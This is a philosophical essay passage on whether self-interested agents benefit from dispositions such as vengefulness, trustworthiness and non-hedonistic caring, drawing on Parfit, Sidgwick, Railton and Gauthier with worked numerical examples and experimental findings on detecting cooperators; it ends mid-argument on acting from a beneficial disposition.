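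### Revenge, with numbers

Suppose a woman faces 20 slights a year at work, and each one leaves her 2 units worse off (all figures are invented). If she is forgiving, she puts up with them and loses 40 units. If she is vengeful, she retaliates every time and loses another 3 units per retaliation in effort and quarrels. But her colleagues know she is vengeful, so some of them refrain from slighting her.

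If fear of her prevents half the slights, ten remain. Each costs her 2 + 3 = 5, so she loses 50 and would do better to be forgiving. If it prevents 80 per cent, four remain, she loses 20, and vengefulness is worth keeping. Writing d for the share of slights that her reputation prevents, the two dispositions are equally good when

$$20(1-d)(2+3) = 40, \quad\text{so}\quad d = 0.6$$

The 20 cancels out, so the break-even point does not depend on how often people slight her. It equals the harm she suffers by retaliating divided by the combined harm of a slight and a retaliation, here 3/5. A person needs to deter very few slights if each harms her much more than retaliating would, and nearly all of them if retaliating would harm her much more.

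So far her reputation has only helped her, but colleagues who are afraid to slight her may also be afraid to work with her. Suppose the joint projects they take elsewhere would have been worth 25 a year to her.

| Share of slights prevented | Slights left | Loss without avoidance | Loss with avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| 60% | 8 | 40 | 65 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 45 |
| 85% | 3 | 15 | 40 |
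| 90% | 2 | 10 | 35 |

The forgiving woman still loses 40, so vengefulness is now the worse disposition at 80 per cent deterrence, and the break-even point rises to 85 per cent. If the vengeful woman lost more than 40 through avoidance, she would be worse off than the forgiving woman even with perfect deterrence. Deterrence and avoidance come from the same reputation, so it would be a mistake to count only the deterrence.

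Some slights never happen because people expect her to hit back. Looking at one retaliation at a time leaves these out and makes hitting back seem a loss of 3, since the slight has already happened. Each retaliation also deters some future slights if her colleagues learn what she is like only by watching her, but it may deter none if they can read it in her face. She would do better still if everyone believed she was vengeful and she never retaliated, but that depends on how well other people can read her, which also matters a great deal to the case for being trustworthy.

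The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to estimate because she cannot observe the slights that fear prevented or the invitations that never came. She remembers four slights and four quarrels, and would remember the same ones whether her reputation had prevented sixteen other slights or none. Her experience in a previous job where nobody knew her would be some evidence, as would that of colleagues in similar posts who let things go. Even then she might not be able to tell 60 per cent from 85, and in that range the answer depends on how many people are quietly avoiding her.

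Showing that vengefulness is bad for her doesn't show which disposition she should have, because forgiveness isn't her only alternative. Suppose she could learn to object once to each slight, calmly, at a loss of 0.5 each time, and that this would prevent a quarter of the slights without driving anyone away. The 15 remaining slights would each bring a loss of 2.5, or 37.5 in total. That is less than she would lose by forgiving everything and, once avoidance is counted, less than she would lose through vengeance at 80 per cent deterrence.

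The calculation contains no moral premise, such as that revenge is wrong or that her colleagues' feelings matter to anyone but themselves. Its premises are about how much slights and quarrels harm her and how her colleagues react, and she can reject vengefulness on those alone. The drawback is that the result changes with the facts. At 90 per cent deterrence she loses only 35, and revenge is again the best option.

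### If she wants revenge for its own sake

Some people enjoy getting even. If she merely enjoys it, the pleasure counts as a benefit, and we can assume the cost of 3 per retaliation already accounts for it. But suppose revenge is one of her terminal values, so that she would want it even if it gave her no pleasure and deterred nobody.

At 80 per cent deterrence, with avoidance, vengefulness leaves her 5 units a year worse off than forgiveness would in terms of her other ends. Whether that is too much depends on what exactly she values. If she values acts of revenge, the four she gets each year make up for the loss if each is worth 1.25 units to her. If she instead minds slights going unavenged, a forgiving life would contain 20 of those a year, and avoiding each need only be worth 0.25 units. The argument doesn't show that she has made a mistake in either case. She may learn from it that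 she loses 5 units' worth of income, friendship and peace through revenge, and she may decide that this is too much. If she thinks revenge is worth the loss, someone who wants to change her mind needs a different kind of argument.

### Looking after oneself

Like vengefulness, the disposition always to do what is best for oneself can work against the person who has it, though this is more surprising.

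Derek Parfit (1984) discussed this disposition in *Reasons and Persons* when examining what he called the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. The rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the agent, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him. Self-interest here means only the agent's own welfare, though that may depend heavily on how things go for people he loves.

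Parfit calls someone *never self-denying* if she never does what she believes will be worse for her. She needn't always be thinking about herself. She can help a friend out of love, as long as she doesn't believe this will leave her worse off.

He calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He sets aside failures due to the person's own incompetence, such as that of a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it but keeps getting caught. The interesting case is a person who always picks the best act open to her and still has a worse life than she would have had with a different character.

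Parfit's example is a writer named Kate (a different Kate from Schmidtz's surgeon). Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and because she cares so much, she finds the work rewarding. She also works so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and is badly depressed for a time. Kate believes that happiness is what is good for her. She knows that if she worked less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. So when she overworks, she does what she believes is worse for her. But she would reliably stop overworking only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her.

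Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of absorbing work is worth 60 to Kate and her collapses reduce that to 45. A year of sensible hours and boredom is worth 20. A year of absorbing work and sensible hours would be best, at 60, but no character she could have would produce it. Parfit calls a set of motives possible if a person could have it, given the general facts about human nature and the particular facts about her own. Kate can only choose between a character that gives her 45 and one that gives her 20, and being never self-denying would be worse for her because it gives her 20.

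The example assumes that Kate has no intermediate option. If she could keep her passion for the books and have a friend drag her out of the study at ten, losing 5 units to annoyance, she would have 55. Parfit is entitled to stipulate that she can't do anything like this, but an actual overworked writer should look for such an arrangement before concluding that caring about the work requires exhaustion. The example also assumes that Kate is right about what is good for her. If a person's good consists in getting what she most wants, then overworking may be better for Kate, since it improves the books, and she is not denying herself anything.

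Parfit thinks that being never self-denying would probably be worse for most people during most of their lives. He offers no survey to support this, but he has different kinds of cases in mind. Kate would suffer by losing an enthusiasm. Other people would be left out of agreements, as Gauthier argued when defending constrained maximisation, a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators.

### The paradox of hedonism

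Kate's happiness comes from wanting something other than happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought this was true of active enjoyments generally. He called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism, meaning that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant.

Sidgwick starts his explanation with games. Before a match, an ordinary player doesn't care about winning and only wants an exciting contest. But the contest won't be exciting unless she comes to want to win while she is playing. Someone who kept her mind on how much fun she was having would never want victory enough to enjoy the struggle for it. Sidgwick also describes a man who finds his life dull and takes up some scientific or socially useful work to occupy himself. The work is irksome at first, and he enjoys it only once he begins to care about the result. Similarly,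 scholars need a curiosity that takes their minds off themselves, and artists get pleasure from creating only if they forget about that pleasure while they work.

Sidgwick saw little or no sign of the paradox in passive sensual pleasures, since a glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating is no less hungry for it. His evidence for the paradox is introspection and the habits of people he knew, including the middle-aged Englishmen who, he says, would maintain that business is more agreeable than amusement. That evidence seems good enough to support the modest claim that attending to one's own enjoyment often reduces it, but we can't tell from it how much, or for whom.

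Sidgwick called the pursuit of happiness "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible person who aims at happiness will put the aim out of mind for much of the time, but he did not conclude that the pursuit is futile. He thought that forgetting the aim in moderation should not be hard, since people forget their original goals all the time and become attached to the means, often to the point of sacrificing the goal. We can't produce a desire by an effort of will, but we can usually become interested in something by working at it. He thought the egoist would have to do without the exaltation of complete self-sacrifice, since nobody can both aim to secure his own happiness and be willing to lose it, but he considered this pleasure too rare to matter much.

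Sidgwick's hedonist alternates between caring about things and remembering that caring about them makes him happier. Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes more exactly how the two can fit together. It distinguishes *subjective hedonism*, the policy of trying whenever possible to work out which act will make one happiest and then doing it, from *objective hedonism*, the view that one should do whatever would in fact make one happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. A *sophisticated hedonist* aims at the happiest life available to him and is willing to give up hedonistic thinking wherever it gets in the way.

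A person who wants to be happy might look at people who resemble him and seem happy. If many of them are loyal friends, he will ask how to become one. Merely seeming loyal won't be enough, because that isn't what makes them happy. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A professional advises the player to devote himself to the game itself. He works at this for some time, comes to love playing, and plays better. He hasn't deceived himself, and he can admit to himself that he still wants to win. He would have stopped following the advice if his results had got worse.

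The sophisticated hedonist meets a similar condition. He does many things for their own sake, or for the sake of other people, but he would not live this way if it were incompatible with his leading the happiest life he could. He doesn't apply this test to every act, only when something goes badly wrong. A man who asked himself every evening whether his wife was still the best available source of happiness would be a subjective hedonist again, and would tend to be less happy as a result.

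Railton argues that a person can care about a friend for the friend's own sake even if he would leave that friend under some conditions. The objection that the friend is then only a means to him confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. A father can care about both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. Caring about someone for her own sake means, among other things, counting her needs as reasons directly, not because meeting them serves some further goal. Those reasons can still be outweighed, and the caring can still end.

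I think the reply works for ordinary friendships, which most people would eventually leave if they became miserable enough.

It is less secure for the deepest commitments. Railton leaves open whether commitments that depend on the hedonist's own happiness are the kind found in the happiest lives. He notes that close relationships often create a sense of duty that outlasts affection, which may require someone to stay when leaving would make him happier. A partner who senses that he would leave may also commit less fully, so that the conditional nature of his commitment itself reduces his happiness.

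Railton accepts that the happiest people may be those who reject even sophisticated hedonism and would knowingly choose a less happy life if it realised other values more fully. In that case, a sophisticated hedonist would have reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton denies that this would refute objective hedonism as a standard for judging acts, because the hedonist would be giving up the belief in order to meet that standard.

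The paradox can also serve as an objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person. Dietz raises this objection in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*. He argues that the paradox threatens the view that well-being consists in satisfied desires too, but that sophisticated versions of both views can escape it.

### Why self-defeating does not mean false

Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory does not refute itself, even if trying to live by it makes a person do worse by its own standard. The only aim it gives Kate is that her life go as well as possible. It does imply that being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but having that disposition is not part of her aim unless it makes her life better, and it would make her life worse. Changing or keeping her motives is something she does, so the theory applies to that too, and it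 implies that she should keep her love of writing. If she made herself never self-denying and was bored for the rest of her life, she would have gone against the theory. Parfit compares her to a patient who dies after refusing to move to the healthier climate that his doctor recommended, a death for which the doctor's advice is not to blame.

Darwall points out that this defence judges acts and dispositions separately by the same aim, so there is no reason to expect the best disposition to produce only the best acts. Utilitarians have long answered their critics in the same way, by distinguishing the standard for right action from the motives people should have.

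Crisp (2013), in *Are egoism and consequentialism self-refuting?*, goes further than Parfit and concludes that the theory, properly stated, is not even indirectly self-defeating. There is a good case for this, because Parfit's definition concerns what happens when someone *tries* to achieve the aim. If Kate tries intelligently to make her life go well, she will leave her passion alone, and her aim will be better achieved than if she had not tried. Being never self-denying would defeat the aim, but trying to live well doesn't require that. Parfit's later remarks in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* fit this reading. He says that acquiring a beneficial disposition is itself an act that serves the agent's interests, so someone who did the best thing on every other occasion but neglected this one would have acted irrationally.

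However, believing the theory may have made some people never self-denying, and they may be unable to lose either the belief or the disposition. Parfit imagines a Satan who discovers which theory of rationality is best and makes everyone who believes it do badly by its standard. The best theory is then a bad one to believe, but it is no less correct. This argument is convincing if there is a truth about rationality that doesn't depend on what people can live by, but it has less force for someone who regards a theory of rationality as advice, to be judged by how people fare when they take it. Parfit allows for something similar in ethics, where some philosophers hold that a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone could openly accept it.

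Another objection is that Kate cannot avoid acting irrationally. If she keeps her passion, she will sometimes overwork, which the theory counts as irrational, but getting rid of the passion would also be irrational. The objector says that a theory of what people ought to do should not demand the impossible. Parfit replies that any plausible theory will sometimes imply this, because in some emergencies it is rational to make oneself irrational for a while, for example to become immune to a threat. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (1996) argues that this and Parfit's other replies are inadequate.

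The objection does show that Kate can't have the motives that are best for her and always act rationally, even though she could stop writing at ten on any particular evening. If she wants to know which character is better for her, the theory still gives a clear answer, since 45 is more than 20 with the irrational evenings included. But it doesn't give her a standard that she could meet on every occasion of her life, and someone who thinks a theory of rationality must provide one has a reason to reject it.

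*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) raises a more practical worry about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Consequentialists often concede that people who calculate the consequences of each act tend to choose badly, and recommend another way of deciding because it has better results. But somebody has to choose that method, and the paper argues that whatever led people to misjudge acts will also lead them to misjudge methods.

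The same could happen to anyone weighing her own character. The vengeful woman may overestimate how many slights she deters for the same reason she overestimates how much each quarrel achieves. By Parfit's classification this is incompetence, so it doesn't count against the theory, but the mistake can still harm her. She has some advantages over someone deciding whether to hit back in the middle of an argument. She can consider the question when she is calm, ask people who know her, and look at how others with tempers like hers have fared.

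## When being trustworthy pays, and whether others can tell

How many agreements a person misses by always doing what is best for herself depends on what others can find out about her.

Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they helped each other, but the one who gets help first will have his corn in by tomorrow, and will then gain nothing by turning out for his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as an early version, with turns, of the game in its title. In the standard game two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. With one convenient set of payoffs, a player gets:

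| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Each player gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating. They needn't be selfish. Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that such conflicts require only people who value different things, and that two parents who each want the best for their own child can easily face one.

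Promising to cooperate doesn't help by itself, since each player still gains by breaking the promise. A character Thomas Hobbes called the Fool makes this point when he asks why anyone should keep an agreement if they would gain by breaking it. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to punish people who break agreements, but Gauthier wanted a reason to keep them that didn't depend on punishment.

### Two kinds of chooser

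Gauthier (1986) compared two dispositions in *Morals by agreement*. A *straightforward maximiser* makes whichever choice best serves her ends at the moment of choosing. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair, mutually beneficial scheme when she expects enough of the others to do theirs, even if she could gain more by defecting.

In the definition that Mintoff quotes, the constrained maximiser cooperates only when she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s/3 to her and universal defection is worth 1/3, so she cooperates when s is above 1/2. The straightforward maximiser compares cooperating with defecting against the same person, and never cooperates because defecting always brings 1/3 more.

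Constraint is also more than a concern for one's reputation. A straightforward maximiser will return favours for years if this keeps the favours coming. But McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, observes that on the last round of a finite series of games only the constrained maximiser will cooperate, provided she expects the other player to be one too.

So why would an agent who cares only about her own ends want to be like that? Suppose first that everyone's character is completely visible, and that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. If she is a straightforward maximiser, everyone sees it and defects against her, and she gets 1/3 every time. If she is a constrained maximiser, she gets 2/3 when she meets another and 1/3 when she doesn't:

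$$r\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + (1-r)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The constrained maximiser's expected payoff is greater than 1/3 whenever r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, is above zero. If r is one half, her expected payoff is 0.5. She chooses no more cleverly than the straightforward maximiser, and in any given game she even passes up 1/3 that she could have had. As McClennen puts it, she gains from her opportunities to choose, not from the choices themselves.

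This argument has a gap even for transparent people. When two constrained maximisers meet, each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each can see this. But it doesn't follow that either will expect cooperation, because each one's choice depends on what she expects the other to do. We could redefine a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, but that definition would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, which starts with a trait we can describe without mentioning constrained maximisers, such as readiness to return cooperation when the other player has already moved. A constrained maximiser is then someone who has this trait and cooperates with those she believes have it. In Hume's story, she is the farmer who helps on the second day.

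### The calculation for translucent people

Nobody's character is completely visible. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), a comment by Parfit led Gauthier to stop assuming that it is. He supposed instead that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Constrained maximisers will then sometimes fail to recognise each other and sometimes trust the wrong person.

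Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting someone, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser will mistake him for a constrained one, while he recognises her and exploits her. The baseline is u′, which everyone gets if a meeting leads to neither cooperation nor exploitation.

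A constrained maximiser adds u″ − u′ to this when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ when a straightforward maximiser takes her in, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected utility is

$$u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)q\,u'$$

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting a constrained one, which raises his payoff from u′ to 1 with probability rq:

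$$u' + rq(1-u')$$

The first exceeds the second when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. It is always more than 1, so constrained maximisers must succeed in cooperating with each other more often than others exploit them. The second term reflects the risk of meeting straightforward maximisers, and is zero when there are none. With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, as in the table above, the condition reduces to p/q > 1 + 1/r.

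In a population with equal numbers of constrained and straightforward maximisers, r = 0.5, so constrained maximisers do better only if p/q exceeds 3. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximiser expects (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.433 while a straightforward maximiser expects (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.400. If q, the chance of trusting the wrong person, rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2.67. The constrained maximiser then expects 0.417 and the straightforward maximiser 0.433, so being trustworthy no longer gives the higher expected payoff.

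The formula leaves out the case where one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her, so that she cooperates and the other defects as a precaution. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. At the payoffs used here, omitting it works against Gauthier. If each player is equally likely to be the one exploited, a constrained maximiser gets 1 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 she gets when both defect.

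The payoffs matter more. Suppose cooperation brings only half as much extra, so that u″ is 1/2 instead of 2/3. With r still at 0.5, p/q must now exceed 6, so the constrained maximiser who did better with a ratio of 4 now does worse. Gauthier presented his payoffs in thirds as typical, but he gave little reason to think they are. The gain from defecting varies, and it is much larger for a banker alone with other people's deposits than for a farmer who stays in bed.

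### Seeming trustworthy

The calculation gives every straightforward maximiser the same chance of going undetected, but some people are better liars than others. In the population with r = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a straightforward maximiser who deceives constrained maximisers with probability f expects (1 + f)/3. This beats the constrained maximiser's 0.433 when f is above 0.3. Someone who fools three in ten of them should therefore be indifferent between the two dispositions, while someone who fools half expects 0.5 and does considerably better as a straightforward maximiser.

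A gifted liar also doesn't have to treat everyone alike. He could keep his word to people who read character as well as he does, and cheat only those who read it badly, preferably strangers he will never meet again. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, pressed an objection of this kind. It is a serious objection to Gauthier because his own premises make such deception possible. If people can learn to recognize the signs of a trustworthy character, they can also learn to fake them.

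Gauthier replied that translucency isn't fixed. Constrained maximisers have good reason to practise telling the two types apart, and on Uzan-Milofsky's account of his argument, practice raises p and leaves q unchanged. Gauthier also held that a just person doesn't merely accept a rule because it benefits her. She has feelings about justice and would feel guilty if she cheated. This suggests why deception might fail, since faking a feeling at the right moment is harder than having it, but it isn't an argument that deception does fail.

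I find the first reply weak on its own. Straightforward maximisers have as much reason to practise deceiving as others have to practise detecting deception. Which side wins is an empirical question that the theory doesn't settle, and the experiments below bear on it.

### Other characters and other populations

Even if constrained maximising beats straightforward maximising, another disposition may be better still. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed *reciprocal cooperation*, which means cooperating only with someone who would cooperate if you did and would defect if you didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson wrote such strategies as computer programs that could read one another. His reciprocal cooperator did as well as his constrained maximiser against copies of itself, constrained maximisers and unconditional defectors. It did better against players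 who always cooperate, scoring 1 where the constrained maximiser scored 2/3. If a tenth of the population always cooperates, the reciprocal cooperator averages about 0.033 more per game than the constrained maximiser.

A constrained maximiser might retaliate by refusing to deal with anyone who preys on the innocent, but each time she refused, she would lose the 1/3 she would have gained by cooperating. Duncan MacIntosh proposes a more radical alternative, in which the agent changes her preferences instead of constraining how she pursues them.

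Gauthier narrowed the disposition he defended. Someone who is *broadly compliant* joins any scheme that leaves her better off than universal defection would. If others know this about her, they will offer her 0.34 and keep the rest. Someone who is *narrowly compliant* joins only schemes whose terms are close to fair and which waste little of the possible gain. Gauthier argued that among equally rational people only narrow compliance is rational. This answers the worry that constrained maximisers are easy to exploit, but not Danielson's point that they are too gentle with people who are even easier to exploit.

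The verdict also depends on who else is about. At Gauthier's payoffs the lowest ratio of p to q at which constraint breaks even is:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | Break-even p/q |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| 100% | 2 |

With a ratio of 4, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the population already practise it. In a population below that threshold, the argument gives no one a reason to start, even though everyone would be better off if enough people did. So it can explain why a trustworthy person should stay trustworthy when enough others are, but it offers much less to people in Hobbes's state of nature, whom it was supposed to persuade.

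Franssen concludes that the argument applies at most to a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, she can't treat r as fixed. Mintoff finds Gauthier inconsistent in assuming that people deciding whether to cooperate must respond to one another's decisions, but that people deciding what to be like may take everyone else's character as given. Gauthier said he spoke of choosing a disposition only to bring out his real claim, that *having* it maximises utility. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because whether having it is beneficial depends just as much on what the others are like. I think the objection is right about people founding a society but doesn't much weaken the argument for someone who already lives in one. A woman who moves to a new town at forty, for example, can treat the honesty of its inhabitants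 as fixed.

The argument's other weak point is exclusion. It needs straightforward maximisers to miss out on the benefits of cooperation, and in a two-player game they do, because their partner defects. Uzan-Milofsky asks how they could be excluded from a road or a lighthouse. Keeping cheats off a road costs money, and if it costs enough, Gauthier has replaced the expense of Hobbes's police with the expense of exclusion. She also considers athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a single rival of cheating, he can't dope against that rival and compete clean against everyone else, so one suspected cheat may be enough to bring down the agreement.

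In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1987) constructs a three-person dilemma in which constrained maximisers cooperate despite knowing that another player will defect. Row and Column are constrained maximisers and Level is not. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, Row gets 3, more than the 2 he would get if all three defected. He therefore cooperates, by Gauthier's definition, and Level benefits without doing his share. Sobel (1996) later argues that nothing in Gauthier's official account requires constrained maximisers to exclude anyone.

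Row still does better by being constrained. If he became a straightforward maximiser, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone and would stop, so Row's payoff would drop from 3 to 2. Nobody shuts Row out, but he loses by defecting because the scheme can't survive without him. In a large group, where one person's defection wouldn't lead others to stop cooperating, members don't have this reason to be constrained.

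Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, defends Gauthier but concedes that if everyone became much less translucent, straightforward maximising could become the correct policy. Gauthier's argument therefore seems best read as identifying conditions under which a person who cares only about her own ends would want to be trustworthy. Whether it would then be rational to *act* on that disposition is a separate question, and Parfit denied that it would be.

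### What strangers can tell after half an hour

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan measured something close to translucency in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put strangers into groups of three and let them talk for thirty minutes. Each person then went to a separate room and played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a lone defector got $3 and the other player nothing. These payoffs are three times Gauthier's. Before learning the results, each player predicted what each of the other two would do.

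There were 198 predictions:

| | Cooperated | Defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

Of the players whom others expected to defect, 57 per cent did, compared with 26 per cent of all players. The difference is far larger than luck would explain, so the players could evidently tell something about who would defect. Supporters of Gauthier can fairly cite this result.

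The players did only slightly better than if they had always predicted cooperation, though. They were right 151 times, or 76 per cent of the time. Predicting cooperation every time, which requires no conversation, would have been right 74 per cent of the time. The players mostly expected cooperation and missed 31 of the 52 defections.

Because the payoffs match, we can roughly apply Gauthier's formula to these results. If we treat those who cooperated as constrained maximisers and those who defected as straightforward ones, r is about 0.74. Players correctly identified 89 per cent of the cooperators and mistook 60 per cent of the defectors for cooperators, so q is about 0.60. If two constrained maximisers judge each other independently, both are right with probability 0.89 × 0.89, so p is about 0.79. The ratio of p to q is therefore 1.3, but with this r it needs to be 2.4 for constrained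 maximisers to do better. The constrained maximiser expects a payoff of 0.48 and the straightforward maximiser 0.63.

So the experiment that best supports the existence of translucency also suggests that, after half an hour's acquaintance, there isn't enough of it to make honesty advantageous. With the same p, players would have had to catch about two defectors in three to reach the threshold, and they caught two in five. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures. Some of those who cooperated would probably have done so with anybody, which isn't constrained maximisation, and one choice over a few dollars is thin evidence of character. People also choose business partners and spouses after much more than thirty minutes, and they ask around first. But the figures do rule out the idea that any better-than-chance ability to read people is enough.

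Later work also suggests that people's ability to tell who will cooperate is real but modest. In *Identifying Cooperative Behavior* (2002), Jeannette Brosig also let people communicate before a prisoner's dilemma, and found that cooperative people were somewhat better than others at predicting what their partners would do. For *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven used a television game show in which contestants talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma for prize money. They asked viewers in a laboratory how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, viewers rated cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. The viewers correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who had volunteered a promise.

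The topic of conversation seems to matter. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay had strangers talk briefly face to face before playing a game. Players predicted their partners' choices better than chance if they had known about the game while talking, but not if they learned of it afterwards. If that holds up, people may be detecting an intention about this particular game more than a standing trait, while Gauthier's argument requires them to detect the trait. An intention formed during the conversation can change before the game, and a person can form an honest intention for each game, and show it sincerely, without having the disposition.

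### Preferences that others can see

Economists have also asked which preferences would survive if nobody chose them. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in 1992, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game*. They assumed that people act on their preferences, but that the number of descendants or imitators they leave depends on their material payoffs, which may be quite different from what they care about. A preference that makes someone turn down material gains can therefore still spread if it leads other people to treat him better.

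In a simple example with invented numbers, a first player decides whether to trust a second. If she doesn't, each gets 1. If she does and he honours her trust, each gets 2. If he betrays her, he gets 3 and she gets 0. Some second players have a conscience that makes betrayal feel 2 units worse, so for them it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and they prefer to honour trust. Their guilt affects what they do but doesn't count towards their material payoff.

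If first players can see who has a conscience, they trust only those people, who get 2 while the others get 1, so conscience spreads. If first players can't tell, they trust everybody as long as more than half of second players have a conscience, because trusting is then worth more than 1 on average. Betrayers then get 3 and honest people 2, so conscience declines until trusting is no longer worth more than 1 and first players stop trusting anybody. All second players then get 1, and having a conscience makes no difference, except that any first player who trusts by mistake will reward the betrayers.

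Suppose that first players read second players correctly with probability a, and trust those who look honest. Honest people then get 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a on average, and betrayers get 3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a. Honest people do better when a is more than 2/3. At a = 0.8, they get 1.8 and betrayers get 1.4, but at a = 0.6, they get 1.6 and betrayers get 1.8.

Even at 0.8, conscience doesn't spread to everyone. Once more than 80 per cent of second players are honest, even a dishonest-looking stranger is more likely than not to be honest, so first players ignore looks and trust everyone. Betrayers then do better again, and the population stays near one betrayer in five. If fewer than 20 per cent are honest, even an honest-looking stranger is probably a betrayer, so nobody trusts anyone and conscience can't spread. The same dependence on the population was a problem for Gauthier's argument.

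Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out a general version in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They let a population contain any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game and asked which patterns of behaviour newcomers could not upset. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable pattern must be efficient, meaning roughly that the players don't miss material gains they could have made together. Otherwise, newcomers could act like everyone else towards the existing population and do better among themselves. If preferences are hidden, a stable pattern must be a *Nash equilibrium* of the material game, in which no one could gain materially by changing only his own choice. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so cooperation there is not stable when preferences are hidden. A newcomer who cared only about material payoffs would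 defect, the cooperators would not know to treat him differently, and his type would spread.

They also considered cases where preferences are only sometimes visible, and the result there seems more favourable to trustworthiness than the experimental findings are. A wasteful pattern that is stable when preferences are invisible may become unstable once there is any chance, however small, of seeing them. In a population of defectors, for instance, newcomers could cooperate when they recognised each other and defect otherwise. They would never do worse than the defectors and would occasionally do better.

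The difference comes from what "partly visible" means in this model. A player either sees the other's preferences correctly or learns nothing, and knows which, so nobody ever mistakes a cheat for an honest person. In Gauthier's terms q is zero, and under his formula constraint is then the better disposition for any p and r above zero. Not knowing the other player's preferences makes trustworthiness less profitable, but it becomes a losing disposition only when players can be deceived.

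A constrained maximiser has some control over this, because she decides how sure she must be before she cooperates. Take the population with r = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, where straightforward maximising was ahead by 0.433 to 0.417. Suppose she and others of her kind become choosier, so that they cooperate in only 40 per cent of their meetings with each other, but straightforward maximisers exploit them in only 10 per cent of meetings. The constrained maximiser's expectation falls to (1 + 0.2 − 0.05)/3 = 0.383, because she refuses to cooperate with many people who would have cooperated in return. The straightforward maximiser's falls further, to (1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.367. Constraint is again the better disposition, although both kinds of people do worse than before.

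## Whether it is rational to act on a disposition worth having

Even if being trustworthy benefits a person overall, because enough other people are trustworthy and can recognise it in one another, keeping her word will sometimes leave her worse off. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates this by extending Hume's story of the two farmers. One farmer's crop ripens first, and his neighbour helps him because she can see that he means to return the help. He is indifferent to her, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he won't meet anyone from the district again. A week later her crop is ripe. If he helps her, he will spend several days working and gain nothing.

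He benefited from being disposed to return help, since otherwise he would have harvested alone. Gauthier concludes from this that it is rational for him to help her now, but Parfit denies that it follows. In its simplest form, the inference is that if it was rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

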